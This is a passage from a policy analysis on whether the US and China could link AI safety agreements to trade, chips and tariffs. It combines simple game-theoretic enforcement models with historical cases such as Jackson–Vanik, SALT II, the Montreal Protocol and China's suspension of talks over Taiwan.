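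Side payments also have a timing problem. A tariff cut benefits the other side's exporters at once, but a promise to report AI accidents has no visible result until an accident happens, perhaps years later. The government that made the promise could benefit from the lower tariff and then not report an accident when one occurred. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing to cut the tariff in stages, each after a successful test of the reporting system.

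### Threats

A threat can lead to the same package as a side payment, but from a different starting point. Suppose the trade deal in pairing A is already in force, so the United States loses 1 and China gains 3. Washington threatens to cancel it unless China accepts the safety deal. China gets 0 if it refuses and 1 if it accepts, so it accepts. The final payoffs are again 3 for the United States and 1 for China, but before the threat they were −1 and 3. Sebenius also counts such one-sided gains from the use of power among the possible effects of adding an issue.

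China has good reason to believe this threat because the United States would gain by cancelling the trade deal. If the deal were worth 2 to the United States as well, cancelling it would hurt the United States, and China might ignore the threat. American officials would then have to cancel a deal they liked or show that they don't carry out their threats. China could also prepare for the next threat by finding other buyers, which would make trade less useful as leverage.

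A safety agreement obtained by a threat may also be hard to carry out. Officials who resent an incident-reporting channel can follow its rules and still answer slowly or send vague reports. Candid warnings require some goodwill from the people who write them, so threats work better for visible obligations, such as closing a facility, than for exchanging sensitive information.

### Shared enforcement

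As with restraint in training, a linked agreement lasts only while cheating brings neither side more than it costs. Suppose that cheating brings a government a one-time gain, G, after which the other side stops cooperating for good, and that cooperation is worth C in each later period. With δ again as the weight of the next period, the later periods have a combined weight of δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The government keeps the agreement if

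G ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × C.

With δ = 0.7, the factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of cooperation per period | Value of future cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | Fails |
| Trade alone | 3 | 4 | 9.33 | Holds |
| Both, linked | 9 | 6 | 14 | Both hold |

The safety deal fails on its own because a government that cheats gains 6 and loses only 4.67 from the end of cooperation. The trade deal holds on its own by a wide margin. If breaking either deal ends both, a government that breaks both gains 9 and loses 14, so it keeps both. Breaking only the safety deal would be worse than breaking both, because the government would gain 6 instead of 9 and still lose the trade deal in the next period.

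The logic of linking issues comes from research on companies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines whether rival firms can keep prices high more easily when they meet in several markets. Like rival states, such firms cannot go to court to enforce their understanding. If they have more reason to cooperate in one market than they need there, they can use the surplus to discourage cheating in another.

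Trade law already allows a government to retaliate in one area for a breach in another. The WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend obligations to the European Union under TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas. An AI agreement could similarly let a government suspend a trade benefit if the other side broke a safety commitment.

Linking the deals helps only governments of middling patience. In the example, the safety deal would hold by itself if δ were at least 0.75, while the linked deals hold if δ is at least 0.6. Below 0.6, the package fails, although the trade deal alone would hold down to a δ of about 0.43. Two impatient governments could therefore lose a trade deal that they would have kept if they had not linked it to safety.

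### Why pooling may add nothing

Bernheim and Whinston also found a case where meeting in several markets makes no difference. Two identical firms share a market's profit equally. Either can take the whole profit for one period by undercutting the other, but competition then reduces both firms' profits to zero. A firm that cheats gains half the profit once and gives up half the profit in every later period, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. Adding a second identical market doubles both the gain and the loss, so the required δ is still 0.5.

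Linking two safety agreements that are equally hard to enforce would do little to strengthen either. If neither a promise to limit training nor a promise to protect model weights would last on its own, combining them would normally produce a bigger agreement with the same weakness. The link needs to include something that both governments value and have little reason to cheat on, which is one reason trade looks attractive as an issue to link with AI safety.

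Trade cooperation may already be using the surplus, though. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) finds that linking tariffs to environmental rules strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other if the two policies are independent. Suppose the two governments have cut tariffs so far that their trade deal is worth 6 per period and cheating on it would bring 14. With δ = 0.7, the deal just holds, because the value of future cooperation is 2.33 × 6, or 14. Adding the safety deal raises the gain from cheating to 20 but the value of future cooperation only to 18.67, so the package fails.

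The governments could save the safety agreement by making smaller tariff cuts. If a more modest trade deal were worth 5 per period and cheating on it brought 8, the linked agreements would be worth 7 per period and cheating would bring 14, less than the 16.33 the cheater would lose as a result. The governments would give up 1 in trade to gain 2 in safety, an improvement overall, but consumers would pay more for imported goods.

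Some experimental evidence supports such a trade-off. Limão cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason, in which players who met in two markets cooperated more in one and less in the other than players who met in each market separately. The markets resembled independent issues, so the result is weaker evidence about issues that affect each other.

### When related issues help or harm enforcement

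Research on related issues starts by comparing what a state gains from cheating on two agreements with the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. The amounts are equal if the issues are unrelated, but if they are related, cheating on both may bring more or less than the sum.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, shows that linkage can help even in identical markets if each extra unit of profit matters less to a firm's managers than the one before. Cheating in both markets at once is then worth less than two separate wins, while losing both incomes at once hurts more than two separate losses. Spagnolo models this preference with a logarithm. If each market yields a joint profit of 2, shared by the firms, his formulas require a discount factor (δ) of about 0.42 when the markets are separate and about 0.32 when they are linked.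 A political leader might have similar preferences, since a president who could explain losing either a trade truce or an AI agreement might struggle to explain losing both in the same week.

In another paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo applies the argument to governments and finds that linking issues can make cooperation harder if they are complements. For example, an inspection agreement might be linked to a limit on AI training. A government that expelled the inspectors could exceed the limit with less fear of discovery, so it would gain more by breaking both promises than the sum of what it would gain by breaking each alone. In the earlier example, future cooperation was worth 14, so linkage would fail if cheating on both deals brought 15 instead of 9.

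Both economists find that linkage works better when having cheated on one issue reduces the temptation to cheat on the other. Limão's conclusion seems to contradict this mostly because of labels. In his model, linkage creates extra enforcement if tariffs and environmental taxes are complements. Cheating there means raising a tariff but lowering a tax, so complementary policies make it less attractive to cheat on both.

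Their work gives reason to doubt that substantive links are always safer than tactical ones. Linking related issues gives officials a better reason to negotiate them together, but it may either strengthen or weaken enforcement. For each pair of promises, negotiators would have to ask what a government that had already broken one would gain by breaking the other.

When the issues are complements, Spagnolo suggests giving them to separate national agencies whose objectives differ from the government's. An agency whose only goal is AI safety, for example, might suspend cooperation after a serious breach even if the president wanted to overlook it. The other side would then take the threat of suspension more seriously. But the agency would need real independence, which the American testing centre CAISI lacks.

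### How a quarrel spreads

Linkage can also let a dispute in one forum end talks in another. Suppose that a trade track and a safety track each have an 80% chance of surviving a given year, and that each would fail independently of the other. If they are linked so that a break in either ends both, the pair has a 64% chance of surviving the year. Three such tracks would have about a 51% chance. Over five years, a separate safety track would have a 33% chance of surviving and the linked pair an 11% chance.

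Linking does less damage if the same events would break both tracks anyway. A quarrel over Taiwan, like the one that stopped arms-control talks in 2024, could end even an AI dialogue with no formal link to other issues. If the trade talks and the safety talks would always have broken down together, linking them would do no extra damage. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the link. If each government showed restraint in trade because it valued the safety talks, each track might become more durable. Each would need a yearly survival chance of about 0.89 for the linked pair to be as likely to last as one unlinked track.

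This danger also weakens shared enforcement. Limão's δ combines a government's patience with the probability that the relationship continues. Suppose the 0.7 in the enforcement example is the product of a patience of 0.875 and a survival chance of 0.8. If linkage reduces the survival chance to 0.64, δ falls to 0.56 and the factor falls from 2.33 to about 1.27. Future cooperation on both deals is then worth 7.6, less than the 9 that cheating would bring, so the linked deals no longer hold. With the same patience, each track would need a survival chance of about 0.83 for them to hold.

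A government can also create a one-way tie without meaning to. If AI officials meet only during trade consultations, the AI talks end when a trade round breaks down, but breaking an AI promise may have no effect on trade. The safety track then has a 0.64 chance of surviving the year, and nobody has promised to withhold a trade benefit to enforce the AI promises. The US–China AI dialogue is somewhat exposed to this problem because it began without its own meeting schedule. The exposure would be lower if the AI officials had a separate date that they would keep even if a trade round were cancelled.

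### Hidden cheating and doubtful accusations

The enforcement model assumes that, at the end of every period, each government sees what the other has done. Exporters notice a new tariff at the border, but cheating inside a laboratory can stay hidden for longer, and a trade penalty may not make up for the delay in detecting it.

Suppose one government secretly breaks the safety deal and the other takes two years, rather than one, to find out. Trade continues in the meantime. The cheating government gains 6 in the first year and 6 in the second, which it counts as 4.2 because of the delay, for a total of 10.2. The loss of both deals also starts a year later, so it counts as 0.7 × 14, or 9.8. The government now gains more from cheating than it loses, even though the penalty is as large as before. Linking the safety deal to trade can increase the penalty for a violation, but it doesn't help anyone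 detect one.

An intelligence agency may suspect a violation of the AI safety agreement but be unable to prove it without revealing its sources. If an accusation would put a valuable trade deal at risk, finance officials will have reason to demand better proof, and small violations may go unpunished. But a mistaken accusation could end both agreements. The governments could agree on smaller penalties for smaller breaches. For example, a late incident report might delay one tariff cut but leave the rest of the trade deal in force.

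Even clear evidence of a breach may not lead to punishment, because ending a trade deal also hurts the government that ends it. The two sides may prefer to forgive the breach and renegotiate. Limão points out that the possibility of renegotiation typically reduces the amount of cooperation that threats can support, with or without linkage. An offender that expects forgiveness also expects to lose much less than 14.

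### Domestic interests

In the models, each government has a single set of interests. In practice, the people who benefit from a safety deal are often not the ones it hurts through trade. Limão shows that a link with overall gains may still fail if a majority of voters or legislators would lose. The result also depends on how a country approves agreements. In the European Union, the Commission has exclusive power over trade agreements, but an agreement that goes beyond trade may need the member states' approval. Adding AI to a trade deal could therefore give more people a chance to block it.

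Industries that compete with imports can weaken enforcement further. In Limão's model, when a government breaks its promise on tariffs, the protected industry expands, and an environmental tax on its production then costs it more. A government that listens closely to that industry has more reason to break its promise on the tax too. Something similar could happen with AI. If a government shut out foreign AI services, its own AI companies would grow and gain political influence, and testing rules would cost them more.

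Some companies may also support linkage to protect themselves from competition. Critics of linkage in environmental policy worry that producers use environmental arguments to justify import restrictions. A domestic AI developer could likewise call a competitor's model unsafe to keep it off the market. Some of these warnings might be correct, but officials would need independent tests to know which.

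### Holding safety hostage

A government that knows its rival will make concessions for safety has a reason to refuse agreements it would otherwise sign. Suppose an incident channel is worth 4 to the United States and 1 to China, and China would accept it without compensation. China could pretend otherwise and demand a trade concession that gives China 2 and leaves the United States 2 worse off. China would get 3 instead of 1 if Washington agreed, but nothing if Washington refused and the talks collapsed.

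Let q be the probability that Washington agrees. Making the demand brings China 3q on average, which is more than the certain gain of 1 whenever q is above one third. China could therefore have a reason to make the demand even if it thought Washington would probably refuse. The United States would have the same incentive if China were the side that valued the channel more. Neither government's calculation includes the harm to hospitals or third countries if an attack occurred without the channel in place.

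Linking issues in this way also makes later talks harder. A government that has already made concessions on other issues to secure safety cooperation may hide how much it cares about safety. Its experts may then say less about the dangers they have found, which is the information the two governments most need to exchange.

Negotiators can limit how far governments hold one issue hostage to another, and how far disputes spread, by deciding in advance how agreements affect each other. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) compares three legal arrangements. Conditionality makes cooperation in one area a condition for cooperation in another. Separation forbids governments to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in others. Open rules leave them free to link issues or not. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*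 (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) uses a model of trade and cross-border pollution to examine a strict requirement to combine issues. The requirement had no effect or helped in some cases, but in others it made an otherwise viable joint agreement unstable.

An incident channel works best separate from trade if both governments want honest warnings and neither gains much by withholding them. They don't need a trade penalty to enforce it, and linking it to trade would expose it to tariff disputes. Tying trade benefits to compliance makes more sense for limits on training, where each side is tempted to cheat, but only if inspectors can find violations quickly and the benefit is large enough for both sides to miss it. A single agreement could include both arrangements, with one clause that keeps the incident channel open during any dispute and another that names the trade benefit a government would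 lose by exceeding a training limit.

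## What happened when rivals linked security or environmental deals to trade and politics

Governments have attached trade terms to security agreements for at least two centuries, which gives a long record to compare with the models of linkage. That record is hard to interpret because states that sign a treaty with a trade clause might have signed it without the clause, and states that break off talks after a quarrel might have been about to give up anyway.

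### Trade offers in alliance and farm talks

A fair test has to include failed negotiations, which leave no treaty. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined a database of alliance treaties with failed attempts to form European alliances, which he found in diplomatic histories. He matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, accounting for factors such as army size and whether a crisis was under way. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. Historians may have missed some offers that the other side rejected, which would exaggerate the effect. After allowing for this, Poast put it at no more than 23 points.

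These estimates depend on very few offers. Poast's data for the longer period from 1815 to 1945 cover 308 negotiations, of which 181 produced an alliance, but only 12 included a trade offer. When he analysed the years before 1860 separately, a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, but he advises great caution because the sample is so small. He attributes the result to European governments placing little value on freer trade until Britain and France signed a free-trade treaty in 1860. In 1816, for example, Britain would help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies only if Spain opened them to trade, and Spain refused.

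Poast argues that if trade offers helped when a state's survival was at stake, they should also help in easier negotiations. But alliance partners usually have a common enemy, so each gains when the other grows stronger. Between rivals, a trade concession strengthens the state that the agreement is meant to guard against. Poast's result therefore applies only partly to the United States and China. It suggests that an offer can help close a deal if the other side values it, but not that rivals will make such offers.

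In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American attempts to open Japanese and European farm markets between 1970 and 1999. The effect sizes below come from the working paper that preceded it, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), which covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the European Union. Davis scored each negotiation from 0, for talks about farming alone, to 3, for a package that governments had to accept or reject as a whole. She then used an ordered probit model to estimate the chances of no, minor or major liberalisation, holding other factors constant.

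Moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the EU. A strong American threat raised it by 38 points in Japan but had no reliable effect in the EU. Even in Japan, threats worked mainly when the ruling party was secure. With a specific threat, the predicted chance of major liberalisation was 15% if the party held 40% of lower-house seats and 74% if it held 60%.

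Davis attributes the effect of linkage to domestic lobbying. Japan's exporters had little reason to argue with farmers over rice until the Uruguay Round of trade talks made the exporters' gains depend on a farm agreement. Japan then ended its ban on rice imports. In looser talks at APEC in 1998, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and business stayed largely silent.

Davis counts each farm product as a separate case, so about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones come from the Uruguay Round alone. If something else about that round favoured liberalisation, the model's estimate of the effect of linkage could be too high. Japan and the EU members were also mostly American allies bargaining over commerce. Her results are weak evidence about a government that would have to accept a military risk in return for exports, or one that exporters cannot pressure through elections.

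### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

President Nixon took office in January 1969 intending to link arms talks with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere. In a letter of 4 February to his secretaries of state and defence (*Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*), he wrote that cooperation in one place could not long survive confrontation in another. He added that he was not proposing "artificial linkages" between particular issues.

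President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to link arms control to the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union wanted talks on limiting strategic weapons, and the United States wanted help in ending the war. In April 1969 Kissinger suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that an American envoy go to Moscow to open the arms talks and meet a North Vietnamese negotiator on the same trip. The Soviet government gave no substantive reply. The arms talks opened that November anyway, so Nixon had delayed talks he also wanted without any visible gain in Vietnam.

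In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam attacked the South with Soviet weapons, and Nixon responded by mining North Vietnam's harbours shortly before he was due in Moscow for a summit. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, recalls that the crisis threatened everything he and Dobrynin had built through their private channel. Soviet leaders still went ahead with the summit and signed two arms agreements with Nixon on 26 May. Their reasons included limiting American missile defences and keeping Nixon, who had visited Beijing in February, from becoming closer to China than to them.

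Trade came later, in October 1972, when the two governments signed an agreement in which Washington promised most-favoured-nation status, meaning tariffs as low as those it charged most other countries, and Moscow promised to pay part of its wartime debt. The prospect of trade probably made Soviet leaders keener on good relations in general, but no particular Soviet concession on arms or Vietnam can be clearly traced to it. A State Department summary of the period's documents lists linkage among the means by which the two men sought détente and a way out of Vietnam. The summary is good evidence of what they intended, but not of whether linkage worked.

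### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

Congress then added a condition that neither government had negotiated. In 1972 the Soviet Union had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to deny most-favoured-nation status and official credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still considering it. This timing is the best evidence that the threat had some effect, although Nixon was also raising the subject privately.

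Kissinger, by then secretary of state, spent much of 1974 negotiating between Jackson and the Soviet government. On 18 October he wrote to Jackson that he had received assurances from Moscow. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes the letter's promise that emigration would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level". Jackson replied with a benchmark of 60,000 people a year. Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter rejecting this account of the Soviet position.

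Kissinger testified on 3 December 1974 at the Senate Finance Committee hearing published as *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974). He told the senators that Moscow would immediately repudiate any claim of a formal agreement and that he could not promise a specific number of emigrants, according to JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep JM-V Legislation Intact*. He did not mention Gromyko's letter, which the Soviet news agency Tass published two weeks later, as JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reported. Jackson pressed ahead, saying President Ford had assured him that he would end the trade benefits if Moscow acted in bad faith during an 18-month trial, according to JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*. Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975. On 14 January Kissinger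 announced that the Soviet Union would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force.

The amendment may not have been the main reason for the Soviet rejection. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had obtained a limit of $300 million over four years on credits to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* says the Soviets had hoped for up to $40 billion and attributes the rejection to the limit. More than 100 Soviet Jews made the same argument at the time, in a letter reported in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S*. They had an interest in defending the amendment, but their reasoning is plausible, because the deal would have required Moscow to accept public supervision of its emigration policy in return for little credit.

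Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union changed as follows. The figures before 1990 are rounded because different counts vary slightly.

| Year | Emigrants | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Before the amendment |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Amendment before Congress |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Kissinger's letter to Jackson in October |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Law in force, trade agreement rejected |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Law in force, arms treaty signed |
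| 1984 | Under 1,000 | Law in force, relations very poor |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Law in force, Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1991 | 179,720 | First American waiver in effect |

Emigration followed the general state of US-Soviet relations more closely than it followed the amendment. It fell by more than 60% between 1973 and 1975, but most of the fall came in 1974, before the amendment became law and after the 1973 war in the Middle East had damaged relations. Critics still took the fall as proof that the amendment had backfired. Supporters can point to 1979, when emigration reached a new high with the law in force. The encyclopedia entry argues that emigration rose whenever Moscow wanted trade, but Moscow also wanted an arms treaty in 1979, and in 1990 it was relaxing controls on almost everything.

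In JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, Jackson blamed Soviet bad faith and opposed weakening the terms. Kissinger thought private pressure had achieved more. Emigration rose about 35-fold between 1970 and 1973, but the amendment was pending for the last part of that period, so the rise doesn't show which man was right.

The breakdown of the trade agreement did not spread to the arms control talks, which neither government wanted to lose as well. The day after Kissinger's announcement, he and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller had lunch at the Soviet embassy and discussed a wide range of issues (Dobrynin, 1975, *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*). Talks on strategic weapons resumed in Geneva by the end of the month.

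### SALT II and Afghanistan

The arms talks produced a treaty, SALT II, that became tied to a war. President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It initially limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. American officials had argued for years over whether progress on the treaty should depend on Soviet conduct in Africa. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought it should, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wanted to judge the treaty on its own merits.

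Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms control treaty, and the next day he stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union. He also led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan until February 1989.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of ratifying SALT II that year, but the treaty was already in trouble. It needed 67 votes in the Senate, where many members thought it favoured Moscow, and a dispute in the autumn over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had cost it more support. When Carter linked the treaty to the invasion, he was partly recognising a connection that senators would have made anyway.

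The SALT II limits survived the dispute over Afghanistan because neither side gained from abandoning them. Each government said it would respect the limits if the other did, and both largely kept within the main numerical ones, though the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking other terms. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded a limit on bombers with cruise missiles. By then, SALT II had shaped both arsenals for longer than the six and a half years its text provided for.

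The grain embargo ended sooner. President Reagan lifted it in April 1981, after Argentina and other exporters had replaced much of the American supply and American farmers had complained. Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude that a trade penalty would not last if it hurt American voters and other countries were willing to sell.

### Trade limits and aid in the Montreal Protocol

Negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol linked it to trade from the start. Members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Without trade limits, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories and sold the chemicals to everyone else. The United States therefore proposed such limits, and the treaty required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later bans covered exports to non-members, and products such as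 refrigerators that contained the chemicals.

These limits threatened to cut poorer countries off from supplies and markets but didn't help them switch to substitutes. The treaty gave them ten extra years to make the cuts. China and India also wanted money and technology, so they stayed out. In June 1990, members meeting in London created a fund to pay the additional costs of compliance. The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

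This is the clearest case of a side payment that worked, because both countries had stated what they wanted and joined soon after they got it. The effect of the trade limits is harder to separate from that of the money, but Taiwan provides a partial test. It could not join the treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it received nothing from the fund. But the treaty let members trade with a non-member that could show it was making the required cuts. Taiwan, which depended heavily on exports, ended its use of CFCs on the timetable for rich countries.

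The case also had unusual advantages. By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had announced it would stop making them. Substitutes were being developed. Few producers remained, and customs officers could inspect shipments.

Russia became a test case for non-compliance by a major power in 1995, when it announced that it could not meet its deadline. The other members restricted where it could sell the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. The penalty affected only the same industry, so nobody had to cancel an unrelated agreement, and Russia got help to meet the original demand.

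### Civilian technology for a promise not to build weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also contains an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to help them develop it where they can. It also commits members to negotiate on disarmament. Washington and Moscow wrote the main drafts together, and non-nuclear states, including Mexico, pushed them to strengthen the commitment on civilian technology.

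Nearly every country eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it tied access to technology to membership less tightly than the Montreal Protocol did, because non-members could still get much of the benefit. For more than twenty years, suppliers sold them reactors and fuel, often with inspections of only the items sold. In 1992 the main suppliers agreed to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, but in 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the treaty.

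Denying technology did give Washington leverage in some cases. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while it was arranging to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, a bomb material, from reactor fuel. American officials privately warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger civilian nuclear cooperation and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. The documents make the connection fairly clear, but South Korea was an ally that relied on American troops, so it was more exposed to such a threat than any rival would have been.

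A serious objection to this bargain is that civilian aid spread the ability to make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the treaty and the aid predated it, so the test showed the danger of the technology more than a failure of the bargain. Iraq is a more direct example because it was a member. It bought a research reactor from France and trained scientists abroad, and inspectors uncovered its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

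In 1985 the Soviet Union agreed to supply North Korea with power reactors if it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined that December, but delayed full inspections for more than six years, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It never received the Soviet reactors. The offer persuaded North Korea to join, but gave Moscow little power over what it did at the facilities it already had.

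Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, replies that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely built weapons, partly because such programmes make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. Both findings could be true, since aid can make weapons technically easier to build while adding political obstacles to building them.

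In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology probably helped it win members, but many of those members also had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, or no serious interest in a bomb. The promise therefore deserves some credit for the treaty's wide membership, but much less for the small number of nuclear powers.

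### Talks that China stopped over Taiwan

China has linked cooperation with the United States to Taiwan by cancelling or suspending existing talks. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022, although Beijing had warned against the trip. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. In July 2024 China suspended consultations on arms control and non-proliferation, citing continued American arms sales to Taiwan.

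| Talks | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 5 August 2022 | Presidents agreed to resume on 14 November 2022; envoys met in Beijing in July 2023 |
| Defence policy | 5 August 2022 | 8 January 2024 |
| Military safety at sea | 5 August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Regional military commanders | 5 August 2022 | September 2024 |
| Arms control and non-proliferation | 17 July 2024 | No second round announced |

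Beijing stated its reasons for these breaks at the time, so there is little doubt about the cause. It is less clear whether the talks would otherwise have achieved much. The arms-control consultation had met only once, in November 2023, and American officials had complained that China did not answer their proposals. China gave up little by suspending it and showed its displeasure publicly.

The pressure did not stop American contact with Taiwan. Another congressional delegation arrived less than two weeks after Pelosi left, and the Biden administration announced $1.1 billion in arms sales that September. It approved nearly $2 billion more in October 2024, three months after the second suspension. In April 2023 the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California rather than Taipei, which Beijing may have counted as a partial success. But Taiwan's government also preferred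 California, and China's large military exercises after Pelosi's visit were a stronger reason for caution than the loss of climate talks.

In 2022, Beijing left trade alone, where a break would have hurt its own exporters, but stopped talks that Washington seemed to want more than it did. The 2024 break was narrower. The two countries' regional commanders spoke that September, and in November Biden and Xi made their statement on human control over nuclear weapons. A forum is apparently most at risk when, unlike the Soviet–American naval reviews, it matters much more to one side than to the other and the less interested side would lose almost nothing by closing it.

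The talks also took much longer to restart than to stop. Defence policy officials did not meet again for 17 months, partly because the balloon incident of February 2023 interrupted efforts to repair relations. Climate talks recovered sooner. The presidents ordered them to resume after about 14 weeks, but the envoys took another eight months to meet in Beijing.

### Inducements, threats and publicity

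| Case | Form of the link | Public or private | Evidence that it changed the other side's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms talks and Vietnam, 1969 | Condition from outside | Private | None |
| Jackson–Vanik | Condition from outside | Public | Some before the law passed, unclear afterwards |
| SALT II and Afghanistan | Penalty from outside | Public | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Aid and trade limits in the treaty | Public | Strong |
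| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Technology in the treaty | Public | Moderate for joining, weak for compliance |
| South Korea's plutonium plant | Threat from outside | Private | Strong, but against an ally |
| China's suspensions | Penalty from outside | Public | Weak |

Terms written into an agreement have a better record than threats added from outside, partly because negotiators use them in different disputes. They write inducements into deals that most parties already want. They tend to add outside threats when they are demanding concessions on something the other government considers vital, such as control over its own citizens or its position on Taiwan. Inducements might have failed in those disputes too.

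The Montreal Protocol also shows that a threat can work if it is part of the agreement. Its trade limits were a penalty, but each government knew the terms before it decided and could avoid the limits by making the cuts. Soviet leaders, by contrast, faced a condition only after they had signed a trade agreement, and their credit would be limited even if they complied.

Whether a deal is public matters most when a concession would look like surrender. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The White House publicly sidestepped the offer. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months if Moscow kept the understanding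 secret. They were gone by the following April. The Kennedy administration had already considered removing them, so it gave up little militarily, but it would agree to the exchange only in secret.

Kissinger tried something similar with emigration in 1974, but he needed a vote in Congress, whereas President Kennedy could remove missiles by his own order. Jackson had to show other senators what he had obtained for his support. He released the letters and the figure of 60,000 at the White House on the day he received Kissinger's letter, and Gromyko's denial followed within eight days.

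## Linking AI safety talks to chips, model access and tariffs

American officials kept export controls off the agenda of the AI talks in September 2026. But the two governments were also bargaining over chips, minerals and tariffs that autumn, mostly through the same people, and either could have asked to trade one concession for another. Specialists in both countries disagree about whether they should.

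### What each side could offer

| Item | Who wants it | Effect on AI risk if the other side hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese AI companies, and Nvidia as the seller | China can train and run more powerful models, and nobody can take the chips back |
| Rented computing power | Chinese AI companies, and data centers abroad | Much the same, but the supplier can end access |
| Access to frontier models | Chinese researchers and cyber defenders | Defenders find software flaws sooner, and so do attackers |
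| Limits on open models | Americans who worry about misuse | Criminals get fewer models whose safeguards they can remove, but businesses lose cheap tools |
| Tariff cuts | Exporters in both countries | No direct effect |
| Critical minerals | American chip and weapons makers | No direct effect |

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, though China may value them less than it once did. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that the United States collects a 25% tariff on the sales. Nvidia, which profits from the sales, argues that they keep China dependent on American technology. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few.

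*Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. It also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who sees growing Chinese confidence in homemade chips. China may still lack enough computing power despite weak demand for Nvidia's H200, because Beijing may want its companies to buy Chinese chips even when they are worse. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a more tempting offer.

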